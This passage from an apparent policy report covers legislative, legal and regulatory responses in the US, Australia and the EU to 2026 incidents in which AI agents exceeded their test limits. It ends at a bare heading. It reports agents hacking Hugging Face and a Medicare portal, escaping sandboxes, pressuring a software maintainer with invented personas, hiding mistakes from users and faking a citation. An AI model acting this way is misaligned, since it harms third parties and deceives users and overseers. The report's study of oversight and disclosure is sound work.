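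The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that this power covers a company's development and internal use of a model as well as its release. It could therefore apply to an unreleased model being tested, whereas Lieu's bill might not.

The threshold is high, however. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. It would have been hard to argue that agents looking for clues about how a test is scored posed such a risk, even after they had taken control of another company's servers.

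OpenAI monitored agents' reasoning in many training runs but not in its cybersecurity tests. An auditor who compared the two in June could have noticed the gap and might have prevented the break-in. It is less clear that an auditor would have noticed, or that OpenAI would have had to close the gap. Fathom (2026), a non-profit group that promotes independent checks on AI, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to press companies to fix such gaps early, instead of having to wait until a catastrophe is imminent.

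### Why the Senate acted in September

Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI on 10 September, seven weeks after the company's first statement. The same day, Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models. OpenAI replied that it had already investigated the incident thoroughly and published a detailed report.

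The timing suggests that the break-in was not the only cause. Two days earlier, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had announced his resignation. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) reports that the senators were apparently also responding to his resignation. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) dates several new efforts to the week after Coxon and other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke out. That week Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

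The employees' warnings gave Congress a reason to act that week, and the break-in made those warnings easier to believe. In a letter asking for a vote on their 2025 bill, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that swarms of hacking agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage agents could do to computer networks. By then there had been several incidents, and the senators used the later ones as evidence of a pattern, which suggests that people don't always get used to repeated failures.

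On 30 September Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, told the senators, "These are our warning shots." He asked for independent tests throughout a model's development. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) also reports that Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, worried that companies might never disclose many incidents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined an invitation to testify.

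Hawley said he didn't know whether AI threatened humanity, but he wanted companies to answer for the harm their products caused, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. In the usual argument for warning shots, people must first see a failure as evidence of something worse, but a senator can want a law simply because an agent broke into a company, just as he might after a faulty car injured someone. The risk is that such a law will address break-ins but not loss of control.

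### Making companies liable

On 1 October Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It deals with a weakness in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which generally requires prosecutors to prove that somebody meant to get into a computer without permission. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains why intent is hard to prove when a company did not know what its agent was doing.

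The bill would make carelessness enough for liability, without intent, in two situations. People who knowingly run an agent would be liable if it recklessly caused hacking damage. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and did not add reasonable safeguards. The federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop an agent's hacking, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

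OpenAI would have had trouble defending itself under this bill. It had built the agents, was running them, and knew they could hack, since it was testing their hacking ability with its usual filters switched off. Its lawyers would have had to argue that the sandbox was a reasonable safeguard, although staff had seen agents escape from a sandbox in May. This is the only one of the three main proposals plainly designed to punish a break-in like July's. But the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so prosecutors could not use the bill against OpenAI for the July break-in.

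Making developers liable might have prevented the break-in. Hawley predicted that companies would be more careful about how they train agents if they had to pay for the damage, which is plausible, particularly if executives could go to prison. Civil damages alone might be a weak deterrent when an agent does little measurable harm. A victim who spends a few million dollars on new servers and investigators can recover that sum, but the developer pays nothing for the larger disaster that nearly happened.

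The witnesses suggested other ways to assign liability. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that existing state laws on negligence and defective products might already cover some cases. He wanted Congress to go further and adopt strict liability when agents injure or kill people or damage critical infrastructure, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness.

Unlike the two House bills, this proposal seems to be a response to the incidents, and it fits them best. A bill written in advance can move quickly, but its sponsors have to guess what will go wrong, and Lieu and Moran guessed that the danger would come from a product already on the market.

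### The lawsuits

On 29 September the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court, alleging that the break-in violated the state's existing law on access to computers. The group wants the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's computers without permission, and it asked for no money. OpenAI acknowledged that the breach was serious but called the suit "completely without merit".

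Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI and Altman personally, asking a court to stop the company from developing new models until a third party approves its safeguards. The complaint mentions agents escaping from sandboxes and creating message boards, but the state had brought the case before the break-in gave it more evidence. Florida first sued in June, and the case also covers how OpenAI advertises ChatGPT and offers it to children, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

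If either plaintiff wins an injunction, OpenAI will face a binding limit well before Congress is likely to impose one. But the injunction would apply only to OpenAI, much as California's suspension of Cruise left Waymo free to expand.

### A morally binding promise

The White House preferred to seek promises from AI companies. On 29 September, Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson met company executives, who signed a document that set out "layers of controls and audits". Trump called it "morally binding". The Hungarian news site 444 reports in *Trump az amerikai hírszerzés vezetőjét nevezte ki AI-cárnak* (2026) that six companies took part and that they can in effect choose their own auditors. At the next day's hearing, Blumenthal objected that a company could decide to stop being morally bound, as Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*.

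Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the group has 120 days to recommend the government's role in overseeing AI. It will also review how agencies learn of AI break-ins and what they can do under existing powers. Trump had meanwhile ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" in official documents, which was a firmer demand than any he made of the companies.

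The task force soon had an incident to deal with. Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and the rest in August. The department processed none of them. *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, from the Polish broadcaster RMF24, adds that an Anthropic model had sent Philadelphia police a false report of a murder.

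In response, the task force declared that telling the people affected and repairing the damage was a national security duty, and said it would not tolerate delay. It named no penalty for a company that kept quiet, and UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that it did not explain how it would check compliance. Despite that headline, the task force's statement did not make reporting mandatory. Clayton was still only considering mandatory reporting on 17 October, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

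Clayton's tone still changed. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that on 30 September he said existing laws on consumer protection and defective products could deal with harm from AI. By mid-October he was telling developers whose products hack websites, "you are responsible". The task force has since set up committees on reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. They may produce rules, or they may leave the problem unresolved until people lose interest in it.

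### What stood in the way

Trump, who had dismissed the warnings about AI as a hoax, has been the main obstacle. In early November he told reporters that he did not mind guardrails if they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

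Competition with China worries members of both parties. At the September hearing, Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, called the choice hard. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, responded by asking why China's government, which tightly restricts the internet and social media, would let uncontrolled agents loose in its own economy. But Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that most of Hawley's Republican colleagues were closer to Trump than to him.

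The congressional calendar made it harder to pass AI legislation. Johnson signalled in September that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the election. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote in December. When members returned, they had to fund the government by 11 December and also finish bills on defence, farming and transport, as Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) had warned.

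In late October a different scandal drew away what attention the incidents still had, when news broke that US intelligence officials suspected a business contact of Nvidia's chief executive of working for China. By December the AI measure most likely to pass quickly was a limit on chip exports, which House leaders of both parties supported. Such limits may slow Chinese developers, but they don't prevent an American company's agents from escaping a sandbox.

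Supporters of regulation also disagree about what they want. Hawley wants companies to pay for harm after it occurs, which doesn't require creating an agency that understands the technology. He opposes letting companies help write the rules or exempting them from competition law so they can cooperate on safety. Obernolte and Trahan want licensed experts to check the companies before harm occurs. Congress could do both, but each approach needs time and votes.

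They also disagree about state law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for developers. Trahan now wants to keep any stricter state law, and Lieu says he would reject a bill that made the federal standard the maximum. Obernolte, the Republican whose name on the bill made it bipartisan, had not agreed to Trahan's changes by 1 December. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that she might go ahead without him.

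### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by 3 January will die, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, but from a stronger position. House Democrats have chosen Lieu for their fourth-highest post. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, although some future committee leaders are lobbying against one because it would take work from them.

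In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. This does not show that AI decided the result, because the question combined concerns about agents hacking companies with concerns about data centres raising electricity bills. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Campaign groups funded by the AI industry had done poorly and groups that favour safety rules had done well, which other politicians will have noticed.

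The new majority cannot pass a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoes a bill, Congress can override the veto only with a two-thirds vote in each house. With every member voting, that would take at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

Some Republicans are willing to work on the subject. In November Moran and two Democrats started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which more than two dozen House members have joined. The group plans to ask its contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies what went wrong when an AI system malfunctions, and then tell Congress how to respond. It cannot compel anyone to answer, but it could help people agree on a cause before every company has offered its own explanation.

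### How far the warnings moved policy

The incidents changed what politicians talked about. Senators wrote a bill about hacking agents, a presidential task force told companies they had to disclose failures, and sponsors of older bills could cite an example that needed little explanation. People who expected a failure that injured nobody to lead only to jokes and a patch underestimated the political attention it would get.

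Almost nothing changed in law. No official appears to have gained a new power over AI agents between July and December. No federal official had the power to suspend OpenAI's tests as California's DMV had suspended Cruise's permits.

However, four and a half months is a short time for Congress. The 1938 drug law took eight and a half months, even though a bill was already pending. Eight and a half months after OpenAI's statement would be early April 2027, about two months after the task force's report is due.

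A law passed next year would be hard to credit to the break-in, since the election, the resignations, job losses and data centres would all have contributed. The law's details would be better evidence of the break-in's influence. Lieu and Moran wrote the exclusion for "structured testing" before they knew that an agent could break into another company during a test. If they or their successors remove that exclusion, the break-in will be the most likely reason.

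## The Medicare portal breach in Australia and the European response

On 24 September 2026 the Australian government told the public that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its health websites in June. Less than seven weeks later it promised a regulator for the most advanced AI, although the agent had taken no patient records. The European Union already had an AI law, passed in 2024, and its power to enforce the part that covers the most capable models began in August 2026.

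### A question about skin medicines

OpenAI had given an experimental model an ordinary research task. According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), the agent had to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

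The portal publishes totals, such as spending on a type of medicine. It blocked some of the agent's requests, but the agent then found that, without an account or password, it could make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed other files, and wrote a small test file to the server. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in *Press conference* (2026) that the agent "didn't accept no for an answer".

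The agent's action was unauthorised, and in one way more worrying than the Hugging Face break-in. In that case OpenAI had told its agents to hack a program and had switched off the usual filters, whereas nobody had asked this agent to attack anything. An agent that respected its limits would have reported that it could not find the figure. But the model lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, so the breach is weak evidence of what those products would do.

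In its first email to Services Australia, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but by the end of September it said the model had done so. Accounts of the agents' contact with three other agencies also differ. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, thought these contacts were "entirely normal" and limited to public information. OpenAI later named all three agencies in its apology, but said its models had not accessed individual crime or medical records there. Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* reports that the data from the Medicare portal has since become public.

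### Ninety-seven days

The public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. For up to 54 of those days, nobody knew about it, not even Services Australia. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face break-in had prompted a review of billions of its agents' training and test runs. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August.

OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to tell Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes the company as saying it was "validating and investigating the facts". At 2.42 a.m. Australian time on 10 September, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia inbox meant for members of the public to report security flaws.

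The government accounted for the last two weeks of the delay. Staff saw the email the next afternoon, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived. In messages to each other, officials worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready.

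Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay and the use of a public inbox. Altman did not attend the parliamentary hearing on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who said OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". A witness from Anthropic said his company would have told the government within days. Both companies acknowledged that no law required them to do so, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

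The timing of the government's disclosure also drew questions. Albanese learned of the breach on the weekend of 19 and 20 September, while he was in the United States to argue at the United Nations for stronger controls on AI. On 21 September Australia joined more than 20 other countries in calling for human control of the most advanced models. Three days later he announced the breach and used it in his UN speech (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, 2026). When a journalist asked whether the disclosure was meant to help his argument, he said the government had needed to establish the facts. Investigators were still working through the documents that week, which partly supports his explanation, but the breach was plainly useful to him.

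### Why a minor breach caused a strong reaction

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that in November Albanese called the breach's direct implications "minor" but added that a similar failure elsewhere might be more serious. He was treating a near miss as a warning, whereas Gwern had expected people to treat one as proof that the danger was overblown.

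Australians had seen far worse breaches. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists several, including the theft of data on about 9.7 million customers of the health insurer Medibank in 2022 and the details of 12.9 million people from the prescription service MediSecure. Human criminals carried out the Medibank attack and exposed victims' private medical claims. The Medicare breach had no victims of this kind, so the strong reaction must have had other causes.

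In the Australian breach, the victim was the government, which could put its signals intelligence agency on the investigation, question OpenAI in parliament and propose a regulator. Hugging Face could publish an account of its own break-in and call for openness, but it could not make laws.

The scheme's name also mattered. Australians trust Medicare, and a headline about an AI agent hacking it suggests stolen medical histories, even if the portal held only aggregate totals.

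Because of the delay, officials could criticise OpenAI regardless of how much harm the agent had done. Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging in San Francisco had a similar effect. Officials were also more comfortable blaming OpenAI for its silence than discussing an old website that let a stranger run instructions on the server. Kwon told the hearing that the breaches were "not super sophisticated", which reflects as badly on the portal as on the agent.

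Still, a government can suffer a breach and do little about it. Agents also got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing*, but President Trump used his own UN speech to attack calls to slow AI down. Albanese had wanted rules before he heard of the breach, while Trump had not. This fits the expectation that an incident strengthens the views people already hold.

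Many Australians were already wary of AI before the breach became public. In an August survey by JWS Research, 44 per cent saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent saw it as an opportunity.

### What the breach added to a planned law

Australia had recently moved away from regulating AI. IDM's *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities* reports that the government had dropped a plan for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI after two and a half years of consultation. The government had also given its new AI Safety Institute only A$29.9 million over four years.

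On 15 July 2026, the day before Hugging Face announced its break-in, the Australian government said it would legislate AI standards early in 2027. *AI in Australia's interests* (Albanese, Ayres and Charlton) concentrated on data centres, which would have to pay for their own power supply and use water efficiently, and on protecting artists' work from AI training. It mentioned safety requirements and promised a list of consumer safety priorities, but did not mention a safety regulator or a duty to report what agents had done.

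Both appeared on 10 November, when the government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered into the breach. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), developers of the most advanced models would have to maintain security throughout development, manage serious risks, let outsiders evaluate their models and report incidents rapidly. They would also have to publish their safety plans and keep up with new standards. The regulator could impose "significant penalties", but the government has not said how large.

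This closely resembles 1938, when Congress added a safety section to a pending drug bill. It is also the clearest sign in any of the 2026 cases that a failure changed the content of a planned law. The breach was not the only cause, because the Hugging Face break-in had already made the subject urgent and a parliamentary committee had recommended all six duties in October. None of this is law yet, but the government has promised more detail by the end of 2026 and a bill in 2027.

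The proposals deal with several different problems:

| Proposal | Problem it addresses | What it might have changed in June |
|---|---|---|
| Security controls during development | Agents exceeding their limits | Could have kept the agent off the server |
| Independent evaluation of models | Agents exceeding their limits, and other serious risks | Little, unless evaluators also test unreleased models |
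| A crime of failing to prevent harm by a model | Agents exceeding their limits | Would have given OpenAI a stronger reason to take care |
| Rapid reporting of incidents | Late notification | Could have saved most of the 29 days, but none of the first 54 |
| A check of government systems by March 2027 | Weak government websites | Could have found the flaw first |
| Data centre and copyright rules | AI in general | Nothing |

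Late notification is the easiest of these problems to legislate for, and the reporting duty has the least opposition, since OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome one. But the duty would help less than the anger about the delay suggests. If the law had given OpenAI three days to report the breach after finding it, Australia would have heard in mid-August, still about eight weeks after the agent got in. To shorten that gap, developers would have to watch their agents closely enough to notice a break-in when it happens, which falls under the security duty.

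The security duty also comes closest to addressing the danger of losing control of AI. It would cover "all stages of development and deployment", and the Medicare breach happened during development. The American kill switch bill, by contrast, excludes incidents during structured testing. However, the Australian duties would apply only to companies that wish to operate in Australia, so a foreign laboratory with no business there would not be bound by them even if its agent entered the same portal.

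The review suggested a new offence for companies whose models do harm that they did not take reasonable steps to prevent. This would fill a gap that the breach exposed, as it remains unclear whether OpenAI broke any law. The Australian Federal Police said in November that nobody had formally reported a crime and that it had not begun an investigation. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The government has agreed only to consider the reform.

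The government and OpenAI took some steps without waiting for parliament. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that the minister responsible for Services Australia asked for the portal's data to move to a better protected site, and that the Department of Home Affairs ordered the check of government systems. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to help work out how developers and governments should handle such incidents. It has also further restricted its agents' network access and is reviewing test runs back to November 2025.

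### The law Europe already had

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already contained much of what Australia was proposing. Since August 2025 it has placed duties on companies that sell general-purpose AI models in the EU. The strictest apply to the most capable models, generally presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American FRONTIER Act. Developers must test these models, including by attacking them, and must assess and reduce risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. They must also keep the models secure and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, lists loss of control among the risks to assess.

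For the first year the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce these duties. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a date the Act had fixed two years earlier. This was twelve days after OpenAI's statement about Hugging Face. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

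These powers may not cover the 2026 break-ins, because the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Medicare agent ran on an experimental model, as did most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI could argue that the Act did not cover them. The Commission would have a better case over the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, though OpenAI was using them in an internal test.

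The Commission's public response was much more general than Australia's. Like Albanese, it signed the September statement warning that efforts to contain the risks of AI were not keeping pace with its development, according to Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards*. By early December it had apparently not announced any fine or order over the break-ins. Its powers were then only four months old, and an investigation could easily take longer.

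Meanwhile, the EU was giving companies more time to meet a different set of duties, which cover "high-risk" AI systems such as those that sort job applicants, assess borrowers or help keep an electricity network safe. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved that date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment entered into force in late July 2026, within a week of OpenAI's statement.

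The timing is a coincidence, and the postponement was not a reaction to the incidents. The Commission had proposed it in November 2025, largely because the technical standards that companies needed were late, and the proposal already set those two dates as the latest possible. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a deal in May 2026, two months before the public heard about Hugging Face. The postponement is therefore weak evidence of how Europeans judged the incidents.

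It would also have made little difference to the Medicare breach, because the high-risk duties depend on what people use an AI system for, and looking up spending on skin medicines is not a high-risk use. The delay matters more for agents that companies use in sensitive settings. For example, a company that supplies AI to protect an electricity network from failures now has 16 more months before these duties apply.

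## Disclosure and near-miss reporting as a substitute for accidents

On 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a near miss. Agents it was testing had targeted real people on the internet, though AISI found no sign that they had harmed anyone. If reports like this can alarm governments and developers as much as accidents do, they can serve as warnings without anyone getting hurt.

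### Ten runs in 122

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, simulated networks on which the institute measures how well AI models can hack. AISI ran seven models on them 122 times in all. In ten of those runs, an agent went outside the test and acted on the live internet, and investigators counted 19 such actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's staff got an alert about unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

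The institute had made this easier than usual. To measure the models' full ability, it gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that nobody had told the agents what they must not do online. In some runs, an error in the instructions also made the task appear to have no permitted solution. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed, so the error can't be the whole explanation.

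Ten of the 122 runs went out of bounds, or 8 per cent, but a product would not misbehave at that rate, because developers don't sell these models to the public with the filters off. The runs also weren't independent. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so one bad run made others more likely. The rate also varied widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. For comparison, Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, relaying a sponsored article, mentions a laboratory that disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, about one in 23,500. Differences in test conditions and in what each organisation counts as an incident probably explain more of this gap than differences between the agents do.

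The warning also put other people at risk. AISI acknowledges that several attempts nearly succeeded and were stopped by an alert person rather than a technical barrier. The near miss might have been an accident if the maintainer had been more trusting.

AISI has since restricted internet access in its tests. It is also building monitors that watch tests as they run, and checking older tests for similar behaviour. The report reached some of the public through *Scientific American*'s article *AI agents went rogue again*. Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the developers' tools, though this is less plausible for a government institute with nothing to sell than for a company.

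### How pilots report near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early after misunderstanding their clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody had a system for warning pilots at other airlines.

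The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers can send them in.

NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone, except over accidents and crimes. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days usually escapes a fine or suspension, though the FAA can still record the violation. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations or pilots who had another violation in the previous five years.

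People have sent in more than two million reports. NASA's analysts alert the FAA, airports and manufacturers to hazards, and the responses have included clearer charts and runway markings. The reports also helped researchers see how often crew members failed to pass on vital information, and airlines now train crews to share it. As with the registries of AI failures, the reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because people choose what to send.

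Few of these changes needed a frightened public or a new law. The reports went to people who already wanted to prevent crashes and could change a chart themselves. For informing such people, near misses are a good substitute for accidents, and they are much more common. But the reporting system itself was created only after a crash that killed 92 people.

A pilot also has a personal reason to report hazards, since they are on board if the aeroplane crashes. An AI developer's near miss may endanger only people outside the company, and reporting it can bring lawsuits and bad publicity. Aviation reports come from many individuals, whose employers can't easily keep them all quiet, whereas an AI developer usually decides as a company whether to report.

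### American guidance on "control incidents"

On 16 October 2026, the US government's standards institute (NIST), signals intelligence agency (NSA) and civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, and so compromises the limits its operator had set. A near miss is an event that doesn't become a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

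This definition is usefully broad. It includes incidents that happen during training, hurt no one, or stay within one organisation. The limits can be implicit, so AISI's agents would count even though nobody had told them to leave strangers alone. OpenAI's agents would have counted in May, when they began using a software store as a message board.

The July break-ins probably influenced the content of the practices more than the decision to write them. Several of the practices look like lessons from the break-ins, including advice to restrict communication between agents and to expect agents to find weaknesses. But the work had started before July. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a meeting of more than 400 people on 14 May, which followed from a 2025 White House plan.

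Once companies have met any legal duty to report, further disclosure is voluntary. They may also tell NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near misses, and explain what the agent did without permission. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that they should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if those systems were not its final target. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says companies should inform the public "as early as feasible", where appropriate.

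The definition excludes cases where an agent follows instructions that an attacker hid in a web page, because the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed. Agents in ordinary use are not the main concern either, since the practices only "may" apply to companies that deploy them. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, objects that the guidance overlooks the organisations agents attack. By the writer's count, four developers disclosed about 30 incidents between July and October, and roughly half reached an outsider. The writer thinks the true number is above 80.

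Voluntary guidance cannot give companies the protection pilots have. The lawyers writing in National Law Review expect courts to use the practices to judge whether a company behaved reasonably. They advise companies to investigate incidents under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, which helps keep the findings confidential in a lawsuit. This is sensible legal advice, but NASA asks pilots to do nearly the opposite and report incidents so that others can learn from them.

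Congress could offer a similar bargain by protecting developers that promptly report unintended near misses. The protection would not cover accidents, so victims could still sue. Congress would have to decide what counts as unintended when a company has deliberately switched off an agent's filters.

### The European reporting duty

The European Union's AI Act requires reporting only after serious incidents. Under Article 73, suppliers of high-risk systems must report when a system leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights law, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They normally have 15 days to report, but 10 if someone died and two if the incident disrupts infrastructure. A separate article requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

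A power company whose agent almost shuts down a grid would not have to report it under Article 73, because the definition requires harm. Much of what happens during development is also outside the Act. Most high-risk duties have been postponed to December 2027, which probably delays many of the reports that Article 73 does require.

Reporting is also harder when several agents interact. In January 2026, Fernández Ashman and colleagues objected that the European Commission's draft guidelines assumed a single system failing on a single occasion. They point out that in Germany's fuel market, pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without any agreement between sellers. Each algorithm may have worked as its owner intended, so it is unclear who would report the result, or when. Similarly, an attacker can split a break-in into tasks that each look too harmless to count as an incident,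 as one did with Anthropic's Claude in 2025.

The July break-in involved hundreds of agents, but it is an easier case than these because all the agents belonged to OpenAI. Responsibility would have been harder to assign if agents from five companies had worked together. The draft also gave users, researchers and whistleblowers no clear way to report what a supplier had missed or concealed. Outsiders have been important in practice, since it was independent researchers who connected OpenAI's agents to the attack on RubyGems.

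### What OpenAI chose to publish

Before September 2026, OpenAI had no fixed system for telling the public about misbehaving agents. In a passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company admitted that it had often waited to combine several cases into one report, or had added them to the documents it publishes with new models.

OpenAI changed its disclosure practice after outside researchers described, on 4 September, roughly 17,000 posts by its agents on a long-dormant German wiki. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that the company explained this by saying the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour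 it had already reported.

On 16 September OpenAI published a disclosure framework and six cases. Any employee can now flag an incident, and the company's safety and alignment teams decide what happens to it. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* gives the deadlines as six business days for a case that is ready to publish and 12 for one that needs a minor investigation. Complex cases can take longer, particularly if they involve other organisations, so a break-in like July's would have no fixed deadline.

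In one of the six cases, a model in training wrote itself notes about hiding its mistakes from users. In another, a model had correctly listed a set of large lakes, but the user wanted a web source, so the model uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that. This happened in October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI discovered it on 25 May 2026, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, and published it almost four months later.

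By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of the latest as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months afterwards. The Indian Express lists Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI among other developers that reported incidents months late.

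These disclosures can still be more useful than news of an accident. A developer has the agent's full record, including its written reasoning, which journalists and victims seldom see. In the lake case, an agent faked evidence for a correct answer, and the user would probably never have noticed. But OpenAI says its reports aren't a complete list and don't show how often such things happen, so readers can't tell whether the 19 cases are most of the ones it knows about or a small fraction.

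### Would a developer stop?

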